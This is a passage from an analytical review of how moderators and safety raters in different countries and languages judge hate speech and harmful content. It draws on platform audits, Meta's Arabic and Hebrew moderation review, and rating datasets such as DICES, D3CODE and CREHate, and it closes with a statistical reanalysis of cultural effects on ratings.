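Of the hateful tweets that only one rater had originally flagged, 21.3% disappeared, compared with 20.4% of those that all three had flagged. If Twitter had left hate up mainly because its moderators interpreted the policy differently, the tweets that all three raters flagged should have disappeared more often. A likelier explanation is that nobody at Twitter reviewed most of these tweets, although the audit could not observe that directly. The five months included Elon Musk's takeover of the company and the staff cuts that followed. Tonneau and colleagues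 think the pre-takeover team was responsible for most of what they saw, since it remained in place for about a month and still failed to remove even explicit calls for violence.

### What the reported staffing could have achieved

Tonneau and colleagues also simulated how much hate Twitter's moderators could have caught if they had used the available software well. In the simulation, a classifier scores every tweet for hatefulness, and the tweets with the highest combination of hatefulness and early engagement go to moderators first. The number of tweets that moderators can review in a day is:

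tweets reviewed = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day / reviewers per tweet

The researchers assumed that each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and that three moderators review each tweet. At that rate, 100 moderators would get through about 26,700 tweets a day. The researchers took the number of moderators for each language from a filing the company made in 2023, and assumed that 31% of moderators' work concerned hate speech.

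With this staffing, moderators would have prevented an average of 24.5% of the engagement with hateful tweets in the six languages for which the company had reported numbers. They would have prevented a meaningful share in English, French and German but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Some of this gap comes from the software, which was worse at finding hate in Arabic than in French. It found hate in Spanish comparatively easily, but there were almost ten times as many tweets in Spanish as in German, so a more plausible explanation for Spanish is that there were too few moderators for the volume.

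The actual removals do not show this pattern. Hateful tweets disappeared somewhat more often in Arabic (22.4%) than in German (16.2%). These figures don't refute the simulation, because it measured engagement instead of counting tweets, used staffing figures from after the takeover, and assumed that moderators acted quickly and never made mistakes. Unequal staffing may have caused regional differences on Twitter, but the audit has not shown that it did.

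### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

Outside auditors can see that a post was removed, but they can rarely see why. After the 2021 conflict, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta let an independent body examine whether it moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which had access to internal data, individual cases and Meta's staff. BSR (2022) concluded that Meta had wrongly removed content and missed violations in both languages, but that it had wrongly removed more Arabic content, relative to the number of users, and missed more violations in Hebrew.

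BSR did not publish the underlying rates, and the comparison has a serious weakness because nobody knew how much of the content in each language broke the rules. If one group posts more violations per person, even equally accurate moderators will make different numbers of mistakes for each group. BSR adjusted for population but not for differences in violation rates, and said there was no "ground truth" for how much Meta should have removed. BSR based its finding that Meta missed more violations in Hebrew largely on internal documents and interviews, because Meta had no measure of missed violations.

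The review is more useful for the causes it identified. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so its software flagged far more Arabic posts for possible removal. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and outsourced moderators in the weeks before the fighting. Meta had too few reviewers in either language as cases rose, on some days to as much as ten times the usual number.

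BSR suspected that Meta had sent Arabic posts to moderators who did not understand the dialect. Meta's classifier was probably also less accurate for Palestinian Arabic, partly because it had learned from such moderators' decisions. If so, their misunderstandings would have led it to flag similar posts that they had not reviewed.

One of the most damaging mistakes was a clerical error by a contractor's employee, who was adding terms from a US Treasury list to a list of blocked hashtags. The Treasury list named the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group, but the employee blocked #AlAqsa, which people were using for the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of Islam's holiest sites. Meta then hid the hashtag from its search results.

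These failures resulted from a lack of tools, staff and knowledge, and from a careless edit. All of them could occur even when Arabic-speaking and Hebrew-speaking moderators agree on what the policy means.

BSR also found a problem in the policy itself. Meta's list of dangerous organisations draws on government terrorism lists that focus disproportionately on Muslim groups and individuals. Hamas was on Meta's list but also governed Gaza, so Palestinians could receive a severe penalty for praising something their government had done, while Israelis could praise theirs freely. BSR found no sign that Meta intended to disadvantage anyone and called the effect unintentional bias.

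In November 2024, Meta launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and gives priority to moderators likely to understand it, according to its final response to the review (Meta, 2025). This may have fixed a problem that moderators in the Maghreb described to CDT earlier that year, that they were receiving posts in any dialect. Meta expects fewer errors but gave no figures from before and after the change. It also rejected BSR's recommendation to track how much hate speech targets particular groups. Without such figures, outsiders will struggle to check whether, for example, antisemitic posts stay up more often than anti-Arab ones.

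### When the rule itself is the problem

Moderators can follow a policy perfectly and still remove far more legitimate speech in some languages than in others. For years, Meta translated the Arabic word "shaheed" as "martyr", treated it as praise, and removed any post that used it for someone on its list of dangerous individuals. According to the Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”* (2024), Meta thought the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

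"Shaheed" can glorify a terrorist, but people also use it for victims of accidents, disasters and political violence, and some Muslim communities use it as a given name or surname. Moderators were not allowed to consider what a post about a listed person meant. Meta normally let users report on such people, discuss them neutrally or condemn them, but it did not apply these exceptions to "shaheed", so even a news report that used the word for a listed person broke the rule. Meta knew that it was probably removing a lot of harmless Arabic speech and began reviewing the rule in 2020, but its staff could not agree on a replacement.

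Moderators in Cairo and California could have agreed on every one of these removals, and a quality auditor would have marked their decisions as correct. The removals still mainly affected speakers of Arabic and of languages that have borrowed the word.

The Oversight Board recommended that Meta remove posts using the term “shaheed” only if they broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent or a call to use or carry a weapon, or a reference to an attack listed by Meta. Meta had proposed six signals. Its staff compared the two approaches by labelling real posts from markets where people often use the word. Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed”* (2024) reports that initial results suggested the shorter list caught the most potentially harmful posts without restricting too much other speech. Meta agreed to adopt it.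 The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes the change as effectively ending the blanket ban.

Changing a rule does not change the training labels that moderators produced under the old version. Before Meta changed its rule on "shaheed", moderators were correct to label a neutral news report as violating if it used the word for a listed person. A classifier trained on such labels may keep enforcing the old ban unless Meta discards or corrects those labels.

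In a case from Iran, Meta read its rule against violent threats literally and removed a 2022 Facebook post containing the protest slogan "marg bar Khamenei" ("death to Khamenei"), about the country's supreme leader at the time. The Oversight Board restored the post because Iranians use the phrase as a political slogan meaning roughly "down with Khamenei". According to *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025), Instagram posts containing the slogan increased by 29% after the decision. Some of that increase may be posts that Meta would previously have removed, but people also use protest slogans more when there are more protests.

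### Error rates by language

Companies could make outside audits much easier by publishing their error rates for each language. In its opinion on "shaheed", the Oversight Board asked Meta to do this for the classifiers that enforce its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals. Meta replied that it did not expect to share results by language or region.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many moderators they have for each official EU language, along with indicators of accuracy and error for their automated moderation in each language. From 2026, the reports follow a common template, which should make them easier to compare. Tonneau and colleagues took their Twitter staffing figures from an earlier report under this law.

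These reports are of limited use for the cases above, because Arabic, Hebrew and Persian are not official EU languages.

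## Experiments in which people in different countries judge the same material

Audits compare regions whose users post different things, so a gap in removals may come from the posts as much as from the people judging them. Researchers can avoid this problem by showing the same items to people in several countries. But few outsiders can recruit moderators or see a platform's internal guidance, so most experiments use survey panels or paid raters. In some, participants apply a rule or answer fixed questions, which is fairly close to enforcement. In others, they only say how offensive a comment is or what they want platforms to do about it.

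### Mandarin posts and their English translations

In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* (2025), Lien and Vishwanath asked people in Taiwan and the United States whether each of four Mandarin posts violated community guidelines against hate speech, violent and graphic content, adult nudity and sexual activity, or sexual solicitation. The posts came from a leaked Facebook document, which also contained English versions that Facebook had made with Google Translate. Respondents in Taiwan read the originals, and respondents in the United States read the translations. Both groups saw only the category names, without the text of any rule, and the survey did not name the platform.

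The answers differed significantly for three of the four posts. Respondents in Taiwan more often saw a violation in two of the insults. One meant "you go die", which Google Translate had turned into "Monkey", and the other meant "devious woman", which it had turned into "thief". Americans more often objected to a remark about a group of fans, which they read as "Die loyal fans".

This is good evidence against moderating from machine translations, which some Tamil moderators had to do. It is weak evidence of how people in Taiwan and the United States interpret the same rule, because the two groups judged texts with different meanings. One of the researchers, a native Mandarin speaker, had translated the posts properly, but the survey did not use those translations. Showing the proper translations to a second group of Americans would have helped separate translation errors from other differences.

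The American answers were also unreliable. Each survey contained five harmless statements, such as a birthday greeting to a son, and 99 of the 274 American respondents called at least two of them violations. Only 12 of the 100 respondents in Taiwan did so. Lien and Vishwanath excluded everyone who failed this check, but someone who answered by tossing a coin would have passed it about one time in five.

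### Chatbot conversations rated in the United States and India

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment much closer to the way AI developers collect safety ratings. Google recruited 93 raters in India and 80 in the United States to judge a chatbot's last reply in 990 conversations where people had tried to provoke it into an unsafe answer. It later identified 13 of the 173 raters as unreliable. Each conversation in this dataset, DICES-990, has 60 to 70 ratings, whereas most datasets have three to five per item. The raters were paid contractors, according to *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), so they probably resembled the people who produce training data more than an ordinary survey panel does.

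Some of the conversations look harmless. *SimBench* (2025) reproduces one in which a user says they are fine, and the chatbot answers that they don't have to talk to it if they don't want to. Raters answered 24 questions about replies like this, including whether the reply could directly facilitate serious and immediate harm, incited hatred or contained misinformation. This resembles prescriptive rating because everyone checked the same criteria, but raters still had to decide for themselves what counts as serious harm.

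Raters answered each question "yes", "no" or "unsure", and a single "yes" made their overall verdict on the conversation "unsafe". This way of combining answers can make small differences between raters look large. Suppose a rater wrongly answers "yes" to 1% of the questions, and these errors are independent. The rater will call a harmless conversation unsafe with probability 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. If the error rate is 2%, the probability rises to 38%. A slightly more careless group of raters could therefore look much stricter.

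*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) compared American and Indian raters using their individual answers instead of overall verdicts. For each conversation, the researchers coded a rater's answers as 72 entries, one for each possible answer to each question, and calculated the distance between pairs of raters. The average distance was 0.030 between two Americans and 0.064 between two Indians. Each differing answer changes two entries, so if the distance is the share of entries that differed, two Americans disagreed on about 1 of the 24 questions and two Indians on about 2.3.

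The Indian raters were less uniform, but the comparison does not show whether they were stricter or more lenient than the Americans. Recruitment may also have contributed to the gap. Google hired raters through two pools, and Indians from Pool 1 (0.045) disagreed with one another about as much as Americans from Pool 2 (0.043). Indian men from Pool 2 disagreed most (0.123). Pool 2 had only 12 Indian raters, men and women combined, so a few erratic raters may account for much of the difference between the countries.

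Some raters also disagreed with themselves. Google ran the experiment twice, four months apart, and 19 people took part both times. Eleven of them contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times, and one did so 3,199 times. Ten contradictions are few for someone who answered 25 questions about each of several hundred conversations, but a person who contradicted themselves thousands of times was probably guessing or had changed their understanding of the task. Without repeat ratings, researchers would mistake this inconsistency for disagreement between people.

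On about a quarter of the conversations, the raters split almost evenly, with 15 to 25 on each side. Three raters drawn at random from an evenly divided group would all agree a quarter of the time, making a contested conversation look clear-cut. A company that used three raters in each country could easily get opposite verdicts on such a conversation even if opinion in the two countries was identical.

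National averages can also hide large disagreements within a country. Homan and colleagues give an example from DICES-350, a companion dataset in which only American raters judged 350 conversations. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of the 23 Black raters, 70% called the reply unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. A company that hired American raters without considering race could get either verdict, depending on whom it hired.

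### The wording of a rule and its purpose

In the experiments above, people interpreted brief category names or questions. Psychologists and legal scholars have tested more directly what people do when a rule's wording and its purpose conflict, as in Fuller's example of the military truck in the park. In *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism*, Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues (2022) surveyed people in 15 countries about cases in which someone broke the letter of a rule but not its spirit, or the reverse. People mostly went by the letter, but how strongly varied markedly between countries, mainly because people's moral view of the act influenced their verdict more in some countries than in others.

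This is probably the best experimental evidence that people in different countries can apply the same written rule differently. It comes from ordinary people applying simple rules, though, and further studies in the same paper suggest that moderators may differ less. Legal experts relied less than laypeople on their moral view of the act and more on the rule's wording. People also moved towards the literal reading in a game that rewarded them for matching the answer of a partner they could not talk to.

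Moderators are in a similar position when their pay depends on matching an auditor's verdict. If they respond in the same way, quality scores should reduce regional differences by leading everyone to apply the policy more literally. That would make moderation more consistent but not necessarily better, as Meta's literal reading of the slogan "marg bar Khamenei" showed.

### Whether a definition narrows regional differences

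In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) ran a far larger experiment in which only some participants received a definition. They recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped the countries into eight regions, and had each person rate 40 English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. Half of the comments were ones that earlier raters had tended to disagree about, and another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. The researchers deliberately chose contentious material, so regions would presumably disagree less often about ordinary posts.

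Half of the participants read a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language as profanity or very rude language that uses hurtful words to insult a person or group. The other half relied on their own idea of offensiveness. The D3CODE paper doesn't report whether the definition made a difference, but an earlier paper on the same experiment does.

Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, found slightly smaller regional differences among people who had read the definition. They measured these differences with an F statistic, which compares the variation between regions with the variation expected by chance. A value near 1 would mean no sign of regional differences. F was 15.22 with the definition and 18.95 without it, so regions clearly differed in both groups. By a rough calculation, each F value has a standard error of about 3, so the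 drop of 3.7 could easily be due to chance.

This fits the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, in which agreement rose with detailed guidelines but not with a short definition. The D3CODE definition also described only the top of the scale.

Average ratings differed modestly between regions. On a scale that apparently ran from 0 to 4, the average was 1.19 in the Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). The differences were statistically significant for 25 of the 28 pairs of regions, but the largest was about 0.4 points, while ratings within these four regions had standard deviations of 1.2 to 1.5. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions.

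China had the lowest average of any country, below 0.6. More than two-thirds of its participants were between 30 and 50, a much larger share than elsewhere, so the result may partly reflect who signed up. The regional differences remained when the researchers left China out.

The D3CODE paper also tested whether people agree more with others in their own region than with people elsewhere. It used a measure of agreement that, like kappa, corrects for chance. North Americans scored 0.14 with one another and 0.11 with people elsewhere, while sub-Saharan Africans scored 0.14 and 0.10. In the Sinosphere, both scores were 0.09. Shared regional perspectives were weak where they existed, and people from the same region still disagreed about most of this contentious material.

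One of the most divisive comments blamed feminism for the existence of transgender athletes and students. Majorities in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Sinosphere and the Indian Cultural Sphere (India and Singapore) did not. This pattern is weak evidence of regional differences, because only about four people per region rated each comment on average, and the researchers chose this comment because it divided the regions. If opinion within every region were evenly split, so that each region's majority was decided by chance, the eight regions would divide four to four 27% of the time.

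Misunderstanding may also have influenced the ratings. Participants could say that they did not understand a comment, and those in North America, Oceania and Western Europe did so for about 6% of comments, compared with about 2% in the Sinosphere and sub-Saharan Africa. People in Vietnam, for example, probably did not understand American internet arguments better than Americans did. They may have been more reluctant to admit confusion, or may have misread comments without noticing. In either case, the dataset would record their lack of understanding as an opinion about offensiveness.

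Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their moral concerns. The 2023 paper reports that people who cared more than their compatriots about protecting others from harm rated comments as more offensive. A person who scored one point above their country's average on this concern gave ratings 0.14 points higher. The country's average had no statistically significant effect, so a rater's own values were more informative than the average values in their country.

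### Hate speech in five English-speaking countries

Using English comments avoids translation errors, but people in Egypt or Japan then have to judge them in a foreign language. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) reduces this problem by comparing Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States, where English is a main or official language. Its dataset, CREHate, contains 1,580 posts, each with one label from every country. The researchers took 980 posts from an existing hate speech dataset and collected another 600 from Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa so that the material would not be purely American.

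In CREHate, all five countries gave the same label to only 56.2% of the posts, and the two countries that were furthest apart disagreed on 26%. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026), which later reanalysed CREHate together with other datasets, reports that about 26 people rated each post, or about five per country. With so few raters per country, the disagreements may not reflect large cultural differences.

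Suppose 70% of people in every country consider a post hateful. A majority of five randomly chosen raters would then call it hateful about 84% of the time, and all five countries would give it the same label only about 0.84⁵, or roughly 41%, of the time. Five countries with identical opinions would therefore label this post differently more often than not. Many CREHate posts were presumably clearer than this, and some of the disagreement must reflect real differences between countries, but the share of posts without consensus overstates how much the countries differ.

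### Which violations people consider worst

Companies also have to decide which violations to deal with first and how harshly to punish them. In the Facebook-funded study *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. The researchers described 66 types of harmful content, such as a post calling people from a certain country insects, and showed each participant half of the descriptions in the country's main language. For each one, participants said how much they would fine the person who posted the content and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately.

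Differences in severity between types of content were larger when people answered in sums of money than when they used a rating scale. On a five-point scale of how upsetting the content was, Americans rated sexual images of children 1.88 times as high as "engagement abuse", which mostly means clickbait. In money, the ratio was almost 15. To compare countries, Jiang and colleagues rescaled each person's answers and ranked the 66 types of content from most to least severe.

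People in different countries agreed most about the worst and the mildest content. Harm to children and other vulnerable groups ranked high everywhere, and engagement abuse was always at or near the bottom. They disagreed most about content in between, above all posts selling marijuana. The rankings of any two countries were still fairly similar, with correlations from 0.63 (Egypt and Vietnam) to 0.89 (India and the Philippines).

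Part of this pattern comes from using ranks. A type of content can only be close to last overall if nearly every country puts it close to last, whereas some countries may rank a type in the middle very high and others very low. Chance also easily affects middle ranks, because severity in the American data rose by only about 3% from one rank to the next, and only about 100 people per country judged each type. But chance is a poor explanation for the largest gaps. The highest and lowest country rankings were 45 places apart both for depictions of self-injury and for sexualised content involving minors.

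These answers can help set penalties and priorities, but they don't show whether people would apply a rule differently. An Indonesian and a Brazilian moderator could agree on which posts are marijuana sales and still disagree about how much those posts matter.

### A post that breaks X's rules

In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed only one post to 13,475 people in ten countries. The post called for the punishment of "filthy animals" and closely followed an example X had given of a violation of its rules. The researchers told each participant that the post attacked someone because of ethnicity or skin colour, gender, or sexual orientation, choosing the reason at random. Participants then chose what a platform such as Facebook or X should do: nothing, add a warning label, show the post to fewer people,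 remove it, or suspend the account.

Overall, about 72% of participants wanted removal or suspension, and about 7% wanted the platform to do nothing. Support for removal or suspension ranged from 56.1% in the United States to 82.1% in France, with Brazil and South Africa also near the top. Americans were the most likely to want no action (14.4%, compared with 3% to 4% in Brazil and South Africa). The target of the post mattered especially in the United States, where fewer than half of participants supported removal or suspension when the post attacked someone's gender, compared with about 60% for the other two targets.

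Nevertheless, most people in all ten countries favoured removal or suspension, and even in the United States about six in seven wanted the platform to do something. In every country, people who gave more weight to preventing harm than to free speech were more likely to support removal or suspension. In both Sweden and the United States, support differed by about 30 percentage points between people near opposite ends of this value scale, slightly more than the 26-point gap between the American and French averages. Left-wing participants were more supportive than right-wing ones in eight countries, but political orientation made no clear difference in Slovakia or South Africa.

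The post was modelled on X's own example, so it almost certainly violated the policy. The survey measured whether people support enforcing such a rule, not whether they would recognise a violation. An American who would prefer a warning label might still correctly remove the post when working as a moderator. People who chose different responses may also have agreed that the post was hateful and disagreed only about the penalty.

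### An experiment with trained moderators

None of these experiments gave trained moderators in several regions the same items and one platform's full policy. The audits didn't do this either, because Tonneau and colleagues' raters judged different tweets in each language and Magdy and colleagues' raters all came from Arab countries. Information about where raters come from is also rare. Saakyan and colleagues found only eight safety datasets among 1,062 candidate records that reported both the demographics and the geographical background of raters.

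The lack of trained moderators matters because experts and ordinary raters can judge the same material very differently. For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues also collected labels from Google's own trust and safety experts, who write guidelines for raters. The experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of the conversations. In nearly all of these cases, the experts called the conversation unsafe while most raters called it safe. Training might make the judgments of moderators in different countries more alike, or it might make all the moderators stricter and leave the gap between countries unchanged.

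Arabic would be a good language for testing this, because Arabic-speaking moderators at Meta and TikTok have reviewed posts from many countries. Researchers could recruit a few dozen moderators from each of several places, such as Morocco, Egypt and the Gulf, train them on the same policy and have them judge the same posts. For each post, the moderators would record which rule they based their verdict on and, separately, whether they personally wanted the post removed. They would also judge some posts again several weeks later.

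These data would let researchers begin to separate the four causes of disagreement. They could estimate careless errors from how often moderators changed their own verdicts on the same item. If a regional gap closed when moderators were given a short note about a local insult, the cause was missing knowledge, and if it closed when they were given a clearer version of the rule, the cause was the wording. A gap that remained after both changes and matched differences in the moderators' personal opinions would be strong evidence that regional values influence how people enforce a written policy.

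## How much of the disagreement culture explains

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best estimates come from statistical analyses of existing ratings. Saakyan and colleagues collected 1,062 records by following citations from well-known safety datasets and going through papers from major AI conferences, then narrowed these to eight datasets and reanalysed them. The eight include DICES-990, D3CODE, CREHate and the severity survey by Jiang and colleagues. The others are DIVE (the safety of AI-generated images), CulturalFrames (stereotypes in AI-generated images), PRISM (people's own conversations with chatbots) and NLPositionality (hate speech).

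To compare people from dozens of countries, the researchers grouped them into cultural zones. The zones come from a map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the long-running, international World Values Survey. One axis of the map runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and political participation. Zones do not always follow geography. The Philippines, for example, is in the "Latin America" zone.

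When a dataset recorded several countries for a rater, Saakyan and colleagues preferred the country of birth or longest residence, because recent migrants may not yet share the values of their new country. The choice mattered in DIVE, whose raters all lived in Britain or the United States. Zones helped predict ratings there when the researchers assigned them by country of birth (p = 0.003) but not by nationality (p = 0.34).

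### A model of raters, items and zones

Some raters are stricter than others, and some items are worse than others. A multilevel model estimates both kinds of difference at once, so that a rater who happened to receive the worst items does not look strict. Saakyan and colleagues began with a model that contained no information about anyone's background:

H_ij = β₀ + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

Here H_ij is the harmfulness rating that rater i gave item j, and β₀ is the overall average. The term u_i is how much stricter or more lenient rater i is than the average rater, and v_j is how much worse or milder item j is than the average item. The term ε_ij covers everything else, including careless clicks and one person's dislike of one item. For yes-or-no ratings, the researchers used a version that predicts the odds of an "unsafe" verdict.

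They then added each rater's background:

H_ij = β₀ + β_C·C_i + β_E·E_i + β_A·A_i + β_G·G_i + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

C_i, E_i, A_i and G_i record the rater's cultural zone, ethnicity, age group and gender. Each β is the average difference between a group's ratings and those of a reference group, such as the English-speaking zone. In this model, u_i is only the part of a rater's strictness that these four variables don't explain. If cultural zone explains much of the difference between strict and lenient raters, adding it to the model should noticeably reduce the variance of u_i, which measures how widely raters spread around the average.

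The table compares the model with demographics alone to the model with demographics and zones.

| Dataset | Did zones significantly improve prediction? | Fall in variance between raters |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Yes | 18.5% |
| DICES-990 | Yes | 6.5% |
| D3CODE | Yes | 4.8% |
| Severity survey | Yes | 3.2% |
| CREHate | Yes | 1.1% |
| PRISM | Yes | 1.1% |
| NLPositionality | No | 2.1% |
| DIVE | No | None |

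Zones improved prediction in six of the eight datasets, but when the model also included demographics, they reduced the unexplained variance between raters by only 4.6% on average. Without demographics, they reduced it by 5.1%, about the same as demographics alone (5.2%). NLPositionality was a poor test, because 97% of its raters came from a single zone.

CulturalFrames raises the average and is the least useful of the datasets for isolating the effect of culture. Its raters in each country judged a separate set of images, so ratings could differ between zones because some sets contained more stereotypes. Without CulturalFrames, the average reduction is 2.7%.

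Culture and ethnicity are also hard to separate in these data. Zones predicted ratings in DIVE until the researchers controlled for ethnicity, age and gender, whereas in CREHate zones became significant only after those controls were added. Neither dataset had balanced ethnic groups within each zone, so the model's separate estimates for culture and ethnicity depended on relatively few people.

### Why a clear effect can be small

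The significance test checks whether zones differ at all, and with enough data it will detect even small differences. The D3CODE analysis used 139,184 ratings from 4,075 people. On a scale from 0 to 4, raters in the "African-Islamic" zone gave ratings 0.30 points higher on average than raters in the English-speaking zone (confidence interval 0.24 to 0.36), a gap that chance alone would be very unlikely to produce.

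Individual raters within a zone differed much more, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 points in general strictness. Under the model's assumption that strictness follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen rater from the African-Islamic zone would be stricter than one from the English-speaking zone about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the zones were identical. Knowing a rater's zone only slightly improves a guess about their strictness.

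A gap this small is very hard to detect on a single comment. With four raters from each zone, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of almost 0.9 points, three times the gap. A company would need about 135 raters per zone to reduce the standard error to half the gap.

Zones explain about 5% of the differences in raters' general strictness, not 5% of all disagreement. Those differences make up about 22% of the variation in D3CODE ratings, so zones account for roughly 1% of the total. Davani and colleagues used a different model and attributed 3.6% to countries and regions together, which is still small.

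On the other hand, this model can miss cultural disagreement because it gives each zone only one number. Suppose raters in one zone are stricter about sexual content and raters in another are stricter about insults to religion. If the two differences cancel out, the model will estimate no effect of culture, even though the zones disagree about many posts. The disagreement would be counted in ε_ij, which accounts for more than half of the variation in D3CODE.

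In D3CODE, the effect of gender also varied by zone. Women's ratings were on average only 0.03 points higher than men's overall, but 0.26 points higher in the English-speaking zone and 0.28 points lower in the "Confucian" zone. D3CODE was the only dataset in which Saakyan and colleagues found clear evidence that culture changed the effect of demographics. It was also the largest, and the only one with age and gender balanced within zones.

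The Confucian zone combines China, Japan and South Korea. About 70% of the women in the zone were Chinese, compared with about 41% of the men, judging by the participant table that Davani and colleagues published. Participants from China gave lower ratings than those from any other country, so part of the apparent difference between women and men may be a difference between China and the other two countries.

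Values may not explain all of the zone effects either. If they did, a country's position on the map's two axes should also predict its ratings. In D3CODE it did, though less well than the zones. In PRISM, zones predicted safety ratings but positions on the axes did not. The axes may leave out the values that mattered, or people in different zones may have used the rating scale differently or had different kinds of conversations with the chatbots.

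### A score for culturally sensitive items

Saakyan and colleagues also analyzed each item separately. Because most items had too few raters per zone, they divided countries into four larger groups, one for each quadrant of the values map. They called an item culturally sensitive if exactly one group would judge it unsafe. A company that recruited no raters from that group would label such an item safe.

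The researchers count the number k of a group's n raters who called the item unsafe. They include a group only if it has at least three raters who are not all of the same gender or age group (or, in some datasets, ethnicity). Since three or five people may not represent their group, the researchers estimate θ, the share of the whole group that would call the item unsafe. They start by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely and then update on the ratings, which gives a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. From this they calculate H, the probability that more than half of the group would call the item unsafe (θ > 0.5).

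The sensitivity score for group q multiplies the probability that most of q would find the item unsafe by the probabilities that most of each other group would not:

S_q = H_q × (1 − H_r) × (1 − H_s) × …

One D3CODE comment demanded to know how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church would need to wise up. None of the 8 raters from secular, self-expression countries found it offensive, but all 5 from traditional, self-expression countries did. For the second group, the distribution is Beta(6, 1), and H = 1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.984. For the first, it is Beta(1, 9), and H = 0.5⁹ ≈ 0.002. If only these two groups count, the score is:

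S = 0.984 × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.98

A third group could lower the score considerably even if it mostly agreed with the first. If one of the third group's three raters had found the comment offensive, that group's H would be about 0.31, and the score would drop to 0.68.

Recruiting a varied group of raters is not enough if the company then keeps only the majority label. In this example, 8 of the 13 raters found nothing offensive, so the label would still be "safe". That label might be reasonable, because the researchers counted every rating above the lowest as unsafe, and the other five raters may all have found the comment only slightly offensive.

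Disagreement can also go in the other direction. One CREHate post praised Uganda for fighting back against "violent homosexuality". Eleven of 15 raters from secular, self-expression countries found it hateful, compared with 1 of 5 from secular, survival countries.

### What the 10% rate means

Saakyan and colleagues classified an item as culturally sensitive if one group's score was above 0.5. The share of items classified this way averaged 10.5% across six datasets. It ranged from 10.9% to 13.9% in the four datasets with the most usable items and was 3.0% in the severity survey. In NLPositionality it was 11.1%, which is one item out of nine.

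With a threshold of 0.7, the average falls to 3.4%, and at 0.9 it is 0.4%. A strict threshold excludes some items because few people rated them. Even if two groups of three raters disagree completely with each other, the score is only 0.88. The drop therefore doesn't show that most of the original 10% were false alarms.

A threshold of 0.5 lets in some chance results. Suppose two groups have identical opinions and each rater is equally likely to say "safe" or "unsafe". With three raters per group, the two groups' scores will differ by more than 0.5 about 22% of the time. If 90% of each group considers the item unsafe, this still happens about 4% of the time.

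Chance should not consistently favour one group, though, and the split between groups was uneven. In D3CODE, raters from traditional, survival countries were the only group to rate 289 of the 485 sensitive items unsafe, compared with 126 for raters from secular, self-expression countries, even though both groups had enough raters for almost every item. In DICES-990, which had only two groups, Indian raters alone objected to 107 conversations and American raters alone to 23. Some of these items must reflect real differences between the groups, but those differences need not be cultural. In DICES-990, a few more careless answers from Indian raters could have produced the same pattern.

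Saakyan and colleagues conclude that a lack of geographical diversity could cause developers to miss about 10% of unsafe items. The 10% is a share of all usable items, including harmless ones, rather than of unsafe items alone. It is also the total of what developers would miss by leaving out each group in turn. In D3CODE, they would miss 6.5% of all items by leaving out the traditional, survival group and 0.3% by leaving out the secular, survival group. The second figure is lower partly because far fewer items had enough raters from that group. The count also excludes other kinds of disagreement, such as an item that two groups consider unsafe and two consider safe. The rate is a rough guide to how often one group disagrees with the others, and a company should not use it to predict how many mistakes its own rater pool will cause.

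### Language models in place of raters

Hiring enough raters in every region is expensive, so Saakyan and colleagues tested whether language models could predict each group's judgments. They trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B on part of a set of 7,119 items from DICES-990, CREHate and D3CODE. They also gave Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano a description of the value axes and asked them to judge items as a rater from each group would.

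The researchers compared the models with a program that always answers "unsafe". They used F1, a score that combines the share of unsafe items a model finds with how often its "unsafe" verdicts are right. The models beat the program on DICES-990 and CREHate but not consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with all four groups. For two of the groups in D3CODE, every model scored about the same as the program or lower.

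All four models were small, and developers have since released much stronger ones. But a stronger model would still have to predict many verdicts that came from only a handful of people. If five other raters from the same region would have reached a different verdict, even perfect knowledge of the region's values would not be enough to predict the original one.

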